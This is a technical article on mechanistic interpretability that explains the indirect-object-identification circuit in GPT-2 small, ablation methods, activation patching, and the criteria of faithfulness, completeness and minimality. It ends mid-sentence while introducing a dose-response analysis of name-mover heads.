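# Minimal sufficient circuits and the circuits that trained models use

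## Three things called the circuit for a task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of predicting the name of the person who receives something, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple rule for solving it is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) stated this rule in *Interpretability in the Wild* and asked how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, arrives at the same answers. IOI has since become one of the most common test cases in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

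In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject (S). GPT-2 small gives each token in its vocabulary, usually a word or piece of a word, a score called a *logit*. A higher logit means a more probable token. The usual measure of success on IOI is the *logit difference*, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name, which is positive when the model gives the right name the higher probability. Across 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3 percent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

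The rule leaves open which parts of GPT-2 small perform the task, and whether they follow steps like the rule's. Researchers usually answer with a *circuit*, a selection of the model's components and connections that they propose as the explanation of one behaviour. A *component* is any part of the network that one can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. But researchers use the word "circuit" for at least three different things.

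The *circuit in use* consists of all the components that causally affect the behaviour when the intact model performs it. This includes components that push against the right answer, as some of the 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small do. The *smallest sufficient subgraph* is the smallest part of the same trained model that still performs the task when the rest is disabled. The *smallest sufficient network* is the smallest network of a given architecture that anyone could build or train for the task, and it can be unrelated to GPT-2 small. For example, in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a network with only two attention heads that solves a symbolic version of IOI perfectly.

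Papers differ in which of these they call a circuit. Wang and colleagues call a circuit the subgraph "responsible for" a behaviour, which suggests the circuit in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as a sparse subgraph, which makes smallness part of the definition. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the line of work that includes the IOI study as a search for minimal sets of components that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test only whether their collection is sufficient and do not claim to have found the smallest one. On that description, many published circuits are strictly none of the three objects but only sets found to be sufficient. How far they are from the smallest set,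 or from everything the model uses, is a separate question.

### A made-up model in which the three differ

Suppose a model has five components that matter for IOI. In route A, component A1 marks the repeated name and A2 copies the unmarked name to the output. In route B, B1 and B2 do the same thing in parallel. The fifth component, N, lowers the logit of the correct name. Each route adds 3 to the logit difference if both of its components are present, and nothing otherwise. N subtracts 2, so the intact model scores 4.

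| Components left running | Logit difference | Share of intact model's score | Prefers the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, N | 4 | 100% | yes |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 6 | 150% | yes |
| A1, A2 | 3 | 75% | yes |
| B1, B2, N | 1 | 25% | yes |
| N | −2 | −50% | no |

The circuit in use has five components, since switching off any one of them changes the logit difference. If performing the task means preferring the right name, the smallest sufficient subgraphs are route A and route B, with two components each. Suppose someone trains a new network on this task alone and finds that a single component can mark and copy in one step. The smallest sufficient network then has one component, which does not appear in the original model.

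Which subgraphs are sufficient depends on what counts as performing the task. If a subgraph has to come within 10 percent of the intact model's logit difference, route A fails with 3 and the two routes together fail with 6. Only the full set of five passes, so the smallest sufficient subgraph is then the circuit in use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that the literature applies both standards under the name *faithfulness*, which is meant to measure how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Some studies aim to find the components that help performance, and these can leave N out. Others aim to find every component with a measurable effect, and these treat a score of 150 percent as an error of the same size as a score of 50 percent.

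The smallest sufficient network never has more components than the smallest subgraph that passes the same test with every other component's output set to zero. Setting a component's output to zero has the same effect as building the network without it, so such a subgraph is itself a small network of that architecture. The smallest sufficient subgraph has no such general relation to the circuit the model uses. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that do not normally move the indirect object's name to the output, but do so when the usual heads are disabled. A subgraph could pass the test because of heads like these, and so poorly represent how the intact model does the task.

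### Components, edges and the residual stream

The additive bookkeeping of the example is less artificial than it may look. GPT-2 small is a transformer, with 12 layers that each contain 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each component reads from the stream, computes an output and adds that output back in. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, the stream does no processing of its own. It is simply a sum:

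final vector = initial encoding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model obtains its logits by comparing this final vector with one fixed direction per token. Write u(IO) and u(S) for the directions of the two names. The logit difference is then the dot product of the final vector with u(IO) − u(S), and because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference splits into one term per component:

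logit difference = (u(IO) − u(S)) · initial encoding + Σ (u(IO) − u(S)) · output of component c

The formula ignores a normalisation step that rescales the vector just before the end. The formula explains why Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics. A component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas the same addition may move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. A component that raises the logits of both names equally has no effect on the difference. The metric therefore measures the choice between Mary and John and does not measure the computation that determines that a name should come next.

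Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts that one can study separately. The *query-key* part sets how much weight the head gives each position by matching a query from the current position against a key from each position up to and including the current one. The *output-value* part determines what the head writes based on the positions it attends to. The head's output at position i is the sum over positions j of A(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j), where x(j) is the stream at position j, A(i,j) is the weight set by the query-key part, and the matrix product W_O W_V is the output-value part. A head at the end of the IOI sentence can help by putting most of its weight on "Mary" and writing a vector that raises Mary's logit. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) passes the vector at each position separately through a linear map, a nonlinear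 function and another linear map, so it can transform the information at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

Many components affect the output only through other components. A1 in the made-up model writes nothing that favours either name, but its mark changes what A2 copies. Researchers record such dependencies by drawing the model as a *computational graph*. A component's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so each term of that sum can count as a separate connection, or *edge*, from the component that wrote it to the component that reads it. Nearly every component therefore has an edge to every later one. The circuit sizes reported in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) imply that the graph for GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges. A circuit here is a subgraph made up of chosen components and edges, and its size means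 little unless we know whether it counts heads, neurons or edges.

### Ablation, and what "sufficient" and "necessary" mean

To test a subgraph, one has to disable the rest of the model. This is called *ablation*, and there are several ways to do it.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros. This removes everything the component supplies, including any constant that later components depend on. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

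*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is much of what the model needs to answer correctly.

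*Resampling ablation*, also called interchange ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on one other input, such as the same sentence with different names. This also preserves whatever the two inputs have in common.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation also partly determines the task. They give the example of a tiny transformer with a known program in its weights, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so the circuit can do without that edge under resampling but needs it under zero ablation. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone who wants only the choice between names. When Miller and colleagues re-tested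 the published IOI circuit under a range of reasonable methods, its score ran from below 0 percent of the model's logit difference to above 100 percent. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selects and tests its circuits under interchange ablation. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of its circuits for completing Python documentation falls to 0.00 in two language models and stays at 0.92 in a third.

So "sufficient" and "necessary" need three things fixed beforehand: a distribution of inputs, a metric and an ablation. Let F be the average of the metric over the distribution. A set of components C is *sufficient* if F stays close to the intact model's value when everything outside C is ablated. It is *necessary* if F collapses when C is ablated and everything else runs. Barez and colleagues turn these into scores:

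sufficiency of C = F(only C running) / F(intact model)

necessity of C = 1 − F(C ablated) / F(intact model)

With the logit difference as metric, route A in the made-up model scores 3/4 for sufficiency and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 for necessity. The two scores agree whenever contributions add up from zero, because what a set supplies alone is then exactly what the model loses without it. With accuracy as metric, the same route scores 1 for sufficiency but 0 for necessity, because route B alone still produces the right answer. The scores also depend on the input distribution. Miller and colleagues found the IOI circuit consistently more faithful on sentences that open with the subject's name than on those that open with the indirect object's.

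The intact model always passes both tests, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes, and this is the main reason for wanting a small circuit. But which circuit is smallest depends on all three choices. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes this explicit by defining every notion of minimality relative to a faithfulness test specified in advance.

### Reading a sufficient circuit as an account of the model

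A researcher who finds route A might report that the model solves IOI by means of A1 and A2, since these two of the five components give the right answer with everything else ablated. That report would lead to wrong predictions. If someone disabled route A to remove the behaviour, the model would still answer correctly through route B. On sentences where route A fails but route B works, the circuit would make errors that the model does not. The report also leaves out N, so it could not explain why the model is less confident than routes A and B together would make it.

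Wang and colleagues proposed a further criterion, *completeness*, to catch such cases. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses, so that the circuit and the model respond alike when the same components are removed from both. Removing A1 and A2 leaves nothing of the researcher's circuit, so its logit difference is 0, but the model without them still has a logit difference of 1 and prefers the right name. The sufficiency test cannot reveal this discrepancy because it ablates route B from the outset.

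*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for small sets of components that preserve a single predicted token. The search succeeds almost regardless of where it starts. It reached a sufficient set on 89 percent of predictions when it started from the components that the method had marked as required, and on 85 percent when it started from the same number of components drawn at random. The median size was six in both cases. Because the search checks at every step whether the known answer survives, its success shows that a sufficient set exists, and the paper claims no more than that. Six components are also not a working model on their own, since the rest of the sequence is still computed normally around them.

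## What activation patching shows about a component

Knowing that a set of components is sufficient does not tell us what each one contributes, so researchers usually test this with *activation patching*. They copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how the output changes. Much of the evidence for published circuits, including the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, comes from such measurements.

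### Three runs and a score

The procedure needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which documents the TransformerLens software library for interpretability research, has an example for GPT-2 small. The *clean prompt* describes John and Mary going to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "John". The *corrupted prompt* replaces "Mary gave" with "John gave", so its right answer is "Mary". The metric in every run is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".

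1. *Clean run.* Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is 4.276.
2. *Corrupted run.* Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.738.
3. *Patched run.* Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. Everything after that point recomputes.

The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

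score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The gap here is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. A patch that raised the logit difference to 0.769 would score (0.769 + 2.738) / 7.014 = 0.50. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean behaviour. The two names have equal logits at a score of 2.738 / 7.014 = 0.39, so a patch that scores 0.3 has moved the model towards "John" without changing its answer.

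The notebook applies this to the residual stream at every layer and position. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the second mention of the subject, so copying the clean stream there turns the corrupted run into the clean one and scores exactly 1. The relevant information stays at that position until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the name. After the final layer, the stream at the last position also scores 1, since the model computes its next-token logits from that vector alone. The scores are not shares of the behaviour that add up to 1, because patching traces one piece of information along its route and each point on that route can score 1.

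### Noising and denoising

*Denoising* copies clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour. Noising a component is the same operation as resampling ablation.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Suppose that components P and Q feed a third component R, and only R affects the output. R needs correct input from both P and Q in an AND arrangement, but from only one of them in an OR arrangement.

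| Arrangement | Noising one component at a time finds | Denoising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| R needs P and Q | P, Q and R | only R |
| R needs P or Q | only R | P, Q and R |

In the AND case, denoising P alone doesn't restore R because Q still has its corrupted value, but noising P alone breaks R. In the OR case, noising P alone doesn't break R because Q still has its clean value, but denoising P alone restores R. In transformers, a late head that depends on an early one behaves like an AND, while parallel heads that can do the same job behave like an OR, as do backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail.

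A component can be sufficient in a denoising test without being a sufficient subgraph. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron turns the combination of the two words into a higher logit for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved value already contains the result of everything before it, so restoring that value restores the answer. But the neuron would not be a sufficient subgraph, since with the head ablated it would never compute that value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a successful denoising result as a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes.

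### Direct effects, total effects and path patching

Patching a component can also change every later component that reads from it, so the result is the component's *total effect*. Its *direct effect* is the effect it has when all other components are held fixed. In the previous section's made-up model, A1 has a total effect of 3 on the logit difference but a direct effect of 0, because it only marks the repeated name for A2.

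*Path patching* separates such effects by changing the value one component passes to another while other components still receive the original value. Wang and colleagues introduced it for pairs of attention heads. They give the sending head its value from another prompt, freeze all other heads at their original values, and record what the receiving component would then compute. In a final run on the original prompt, they insert only the recorded value into the receiver. MLP layers recompute throughout, so an effect that passes from one head to another through an MLP layer still counts as direct.

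Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, with a separate copy of the input x for each path, its output is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

All four copies normally have the same value. Replacing only x₁ changes the direct contribution of f₀, and replacing only x₃ changes its contribution through f₁. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the other. The clean output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12.

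| Copies of the input replaced | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (f₀ directly) | 10 | 2 |
| x₃ (f₀ through f₁) | 4 | 8 |
| x₁ and x₃ (total effect of f₀) | 2 | 10 |
| x₂ (input straight to f₁) | 7 | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ (both routes into f₁) | 3 | 9 |

The direct and indirect effects of f₀ add up to its total effect, because the network sums them at the end. The two routes into f₁ cause drops of 8 and 5 separately but only 9 together, because f₁ is not linear.

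Path patching can also distinguish two structures that look identical when one patches whole components. In one, an early head affects the answer only through a later head. In the other, the early head affects the answer directly, and the later head reads the early head's output and strengthens or dampens the signal.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a well-known minimal mechanism for *induction*, which means predicting that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues had described how two heads can do this. An early head labels each token with the one before it, and a later head, called an induction head, finds the label that matches the current token and copies the token at that position. In a two-layer attention-only transformer, the paths in this mechanism explained 28.2 percent of the effect of the model's two induction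 heads, where 0 percent is as bad as treating those heads as irrelevant and 100 percent means reproducing the model's loss on every token. Adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5 percent. Some of these let the heads match several recent tokens instead of one, and others let one of the heads repeat earlier tokens whether or not the preceding text matched.

### The choice of corrupted prompt

Patching can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show how much this matters for IOI. They denoised each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn, averaged the effect over 500 prompts, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described include *name movers*, which copy a name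 to the output; *S-inhibition heads*, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name; and *negative name movers*, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

| How the corrupted prompt differs | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found | Negative name movers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second mention of the subject becomes the indirect object's name | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
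| The first mention of the subject and the indirect object become unrelated names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The first corruption keeps the same two names but changes which one is repeated, so it reveals heads that carry this information. The second changes the names themselves, which is the information name movers carry. Restoring an S-inhibition head then has little effect on the metric, because the head can steer the name movers only towards names in the corrupted prompt, and the metric counts neither of those. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would miss all or most of a class of heads.

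Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a case where a broad corruption picks out a component that a narrower one rightly leaves out. They prompted GPT-2 small with "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen. The model continues with another number 88.1 percent of the time. Adding random noise to what head 5.6 (head 6 of layer 5, counting both from zero) receives cuts this rate to 82.5 percent, but giving the head its value for a different number leaves the rate at 88.0 percent. One explanation is that the head helps the model recognise that a number is present, without affecting which number comes next.

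Another problem with random noise is that it produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data. On clean IOI sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the subject, the name movers put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the normalised logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the corruption was an ordinary name swap. Noise also made one head that helps with the task appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts that could be ordinary examples of the task, and they suggest trying several.

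### The choice of metric

A metric can fail to detect a component even when patching it changes the output. Under the name swap, the probability of the original answer in the corrupted run is only 0.03. A probability cannot fall below zero, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for counting a head as harmful is a drop of 0.027. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowers the probability by 0.022, so the head is not detected, although the logit difference shows its effect clearly. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability is 0.0005 and neither negative name mover is detected.

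Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely damages the model can raise a score based on the logit difference, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong name. In the TransformerLens example, a patch that destroyed all information about both names would bring the logit difference from −2.738 to about 0 and score 0.39, though it had restored nothing. Checking the logits of the two names separately can reveal such a case.

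Averaging can hide errors too. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every sentence, and a proposed circuit gives 6 on half of them and 1 on the other half. Both average 3.5, but the circuit is off by 2.5 on every sentence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that errors can cancel this way in the original IOI study's faithfulness score, which is a difference of averages. They prefer to measure the error on each input and then average.

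### The choice of replacement value

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the damage from losing information the model needs. *Spoofing* is the damage from the replacement value, which can cause errors in later components, for example because it corresponds to a different input or is inconsistent with what the rest of the network has computed.

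Their proposal, *optimal ablation*, is to use the constant that does the least harm. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let M(x, a) be its output when the component's activation is fixed at a. The replacement is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x)

In practice, the search for a*, the constant that does the least damage on average, starts from the component's mean activation and improves it by gradient descent. Because a* is the same for every input, it contains no information about the particular sentence. Zero, mean and resampling ablation also replace the activation with something independent of the current input, and none of them can do less damage on average than a*, so any additional damage they cause must be spoofing.

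On IOI, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under zero, resampling and mean ablation is an effect of the replacement. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. Replacing the activation with its value on a matched sentence with different names came much closer to optimal ablation, with a median ratio of 88.9 percent, which supports the usual advice to work with closely matched prompts.

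Optimal ablation measures the importance of a component's information about the input, which is narrower than causal importance. A component that writes the same vector on every input scores zero even if later components would fail without it, because the best constant replacement is that same vector. The method therefore does not settle which components the intact model uses.

### Whether an effect carries over

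Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. A circuit diagram usually treats this effect as a property of the head that would hold even if an earlier head behaved differently. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally cannot test that assumption.

A small example makes the problem visible. Let a and b be the outputs of two components, where the second copies the first, so that b = a unless someone intervenes. Both are 0 in the clean run. Compare two hypotheses about the output:

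- Hypothesis 1: output = a + b
- Hypothesis 2: output = a + b + a(b − a)

Patching a to 1 makes b recompute to 1, and both hypotheses predict an output of 2. Patching b to 1 leaves a at 0, and both predict 1. The hypotheses make the same prediction for every single-patch experiment, whatever the patched value, because the extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a. But if we set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first hypothesis predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

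The number of such hidden interactions grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues considered all polynomial hypotheses up to the third degree, with straight-line connections between components. Single patches leave 30 percent of the dimensions of this space undetermined for two components and 71.4 percent for five. Real activations do not lie exactly on straight lines, so in trained models single patches give weak evidence about these interactions rather than none. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models, the interaction they predicted showed up over ten times more strongly, in mean square, when they patched both components at once.

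They then tested the assumption on IOI, with S-inhibition heads as the earlier components and name movers as the later ones. They compared the effect of replacing a name mover's output before and after changing an S-inhibition head. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size, although in single cases it changed by much more. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, but a comparison with heads that have no known role in IOI was inconclusive. So these heads' contributions are close to additive at the output. But S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and the experiment blocks this path by setting the name mover's output directly. The result therefore does not justify adding up ordinary patching effects, where the name mover's output can change in response.

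The effects of patching layers individually do not always add up to the effect of patching them together. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The peak effect of patching a group together was typically at least 20 percent larger than the sum of its layers' individual effects. Researchers still use direct patching as the standard for checking faster gradient-based estimates, as in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026).

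### From single components to a circuit

In the made-up model from the previous section, A1 and A2 together add 3 to the logit difference, B1 and B2 together add another 3, and N subtracts 2. Suppose the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, so that no component contributes anything in the corrupted run.

| Component | Fall in logit difference when noised | Rise in logit difference when denoised |
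|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 0 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 |
| B1 | 3 | 0 |
| B2 | 3 | 3 |
| N | −2 | −2 |

Noising finds all five components of the circuit in use. But their effects sum to 10, whereas the intact model scores only 4, and the effects don't show that A1 works with A2 and not with B1. If the researcher had measured accuracy, noising would have found none of the components, because the model still scores the right name higher than the wrong one after each individual patch. The denoising effects sum to 4, but denoising misses A1 and B1.

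Neither the noising column nor the denoising column identifies a smallest sufficient subgraph. Only two of the six possible pairs of components are sufficient. The two components with the largest denoising effects, A2 and B2, score 0 when everything else is ablated. All four components have the same noising effect, so ranking by noising doesn't favor any pair.

Patching a single component comes closest to identifying the circuit a model uses. If noising the component changes a continuous metric and the replacement value is sensible, the component affects the behaviour on those prompts. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence, because another component may compensate or the two prompts may not differ in the relevant way. Patching many components at once helps detect components that compensate for each other. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside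 it on a wide range of prompts.

That test still establishes only sufficiency. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. With five components, noising any one of them changes nothing, and any three are sufficient by themselves. This gives ten smallest sufficient sets, none of which contains everything the model uses. Something similar happens in trained language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a patching-based search repeatedly on the same models and obtained circuits with different edges that were functionally interchangeable.

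Activation patching cannot identify the smallest sufficient network. Each patch intervenes on an existing network, so it cannot show whether a different network could do the task with fewer parts.

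## The circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the indirect object

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching to identify the attention heads that directly affect the logit difference, then the heads that feed those heads, and so on back to the heads that read the names. Each time, they replaced one head's signal with the signal it produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names instead, and they kept the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most. The model has an average logit difference of 3.56 and an accuracy of 99.3 percent. The circuit they proposed to explain this performance contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The first number in a head's name gives its layer.

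| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Label each word with the word before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second mention of the subject to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Make the same link using the previous token heads' labels |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the subject |
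| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the indirect object to the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Make up for the name movers when these are disabled |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

### From a repeated name to an answer

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads get much the same information less directly. A previous token head has already recorded at "went" that the word before it is "John", and the induction heads use this record to attend to "went".

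S-inhibition heads act at the last word, "to". They put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy information from it to the last position, where it enters the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise Mary's logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed a name's representation directly through the output-value part of each name mover. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

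This is close to the simple rule of crossing out the repeated name, except that the model mostly crosses out a position. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers which name to avoid, or where in the sentence not to look. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For example, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal intact. The resulting logit differences were:

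| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and a random name signal counts as 0. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, and reversing it alone makes the model prefer "John".

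The circuit contains only attention heads, but the MLP layers keep running in all the tests below. Removing any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but removing all of these later layers together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLP layers in place.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in a set K.

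- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in C, there should be some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports a faithfulness gap of 0.46 between the model's logit difference and the circuit's, which means the circuit reaches 87 percent of the model's value. However, the paper's appendix lists 2.62 for the full circuit in the minimality tests, which would be only 74 percent. Re-tests by Miller and colleagues showed that the faithfulness score is sensitive to details of the method.

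Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built up one head at a time by a greedy search for large gaps. The random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's logit difference. The definition requires a small gap for every subset, so the circuit is not complete. One of the sets the search found combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and it is hard to tell from such mixtures what the circuit is missing.

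For minimality, a few of the published tests show how the criterion works:

| Head tested | Heads removed beforehand | Logit difference before removing it | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | none | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 7.3 (S-inhibition) | the other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 11.9 (backup) | name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

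All 26 heads pass, meaning that removing each one after some other heads are gone changes the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the model's 3.56. This requirement is weak. Head 11.9 passes with a change of 0.04, measured when most of the heads that do the copying are already missing. The change can also be in either direction, so head 9.6 passes even though the circuit did slightly better without it in that test.

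Redundant heads can therefore stay in a "minimal" circuit. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two parallel mechanisms, much like routes A and B in the made-up model. Every head in one mechanism passes the minimality criterion because it becomes essential once the other mechanism is removed. The two together count as minimal, although a smallest sufficient subgraph would contain only one of them. The criterion does exclude heads that are irrelevant to the task.

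Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller "naive" circuit, which is more faithful to the model than their full circuit, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. Its 13 heads are the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. The gap is probably smaller because the naive circuit leaves out both the backup heads, which raise the logit difference, and the negative heads, which lower it, so the two omissions partly cancel.

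The naive circuit fails on completeness. The model does much better than the naive circuit when the same random subsets or whole classes of heads are removed from both, because the model still has its backup heads. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for the naive circuit and the larger one. The extra 13 heads make the circuit better at predicting the effects of ordinary knockouts, but not of the worst ones.

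### Backup name movers and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated the three they knew of, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found other heads that now supported the right answer. They kept eight, using a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. Four of these heads look like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, head 11.2 favours the subject, and head 9.7 attends to the subject and writes against it.

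Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured more closely how the backups take over from the name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their original values to prevent them from responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response helps maintain performance.

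Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in every such measurement on the intact model. They instead measure the effect of ablating each head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. Under this method, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also reports, from 240 combinations of ablated heads, that the backups look relatively unimportant as long as the name movers work.

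Gong and colleagues also compared how much the logit difference changes when circuits and the full model lose the name movers. The change differed from the full model's by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.30 for the published circuit, which includes them. Adding the eight heads their own method ranked highest to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, so Wang and colleagues' list of backups is probably not the best one.

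It is tempting to picture the backups as spare parts that switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair comes from couplings that are already at work in the intact model. Instead of deleting name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they varied how strongly these heads signal the right name over the wrong one. Call this strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no preference and −1 is a reversed preference. They then fitted a line to each later head's contribution to the right answer:

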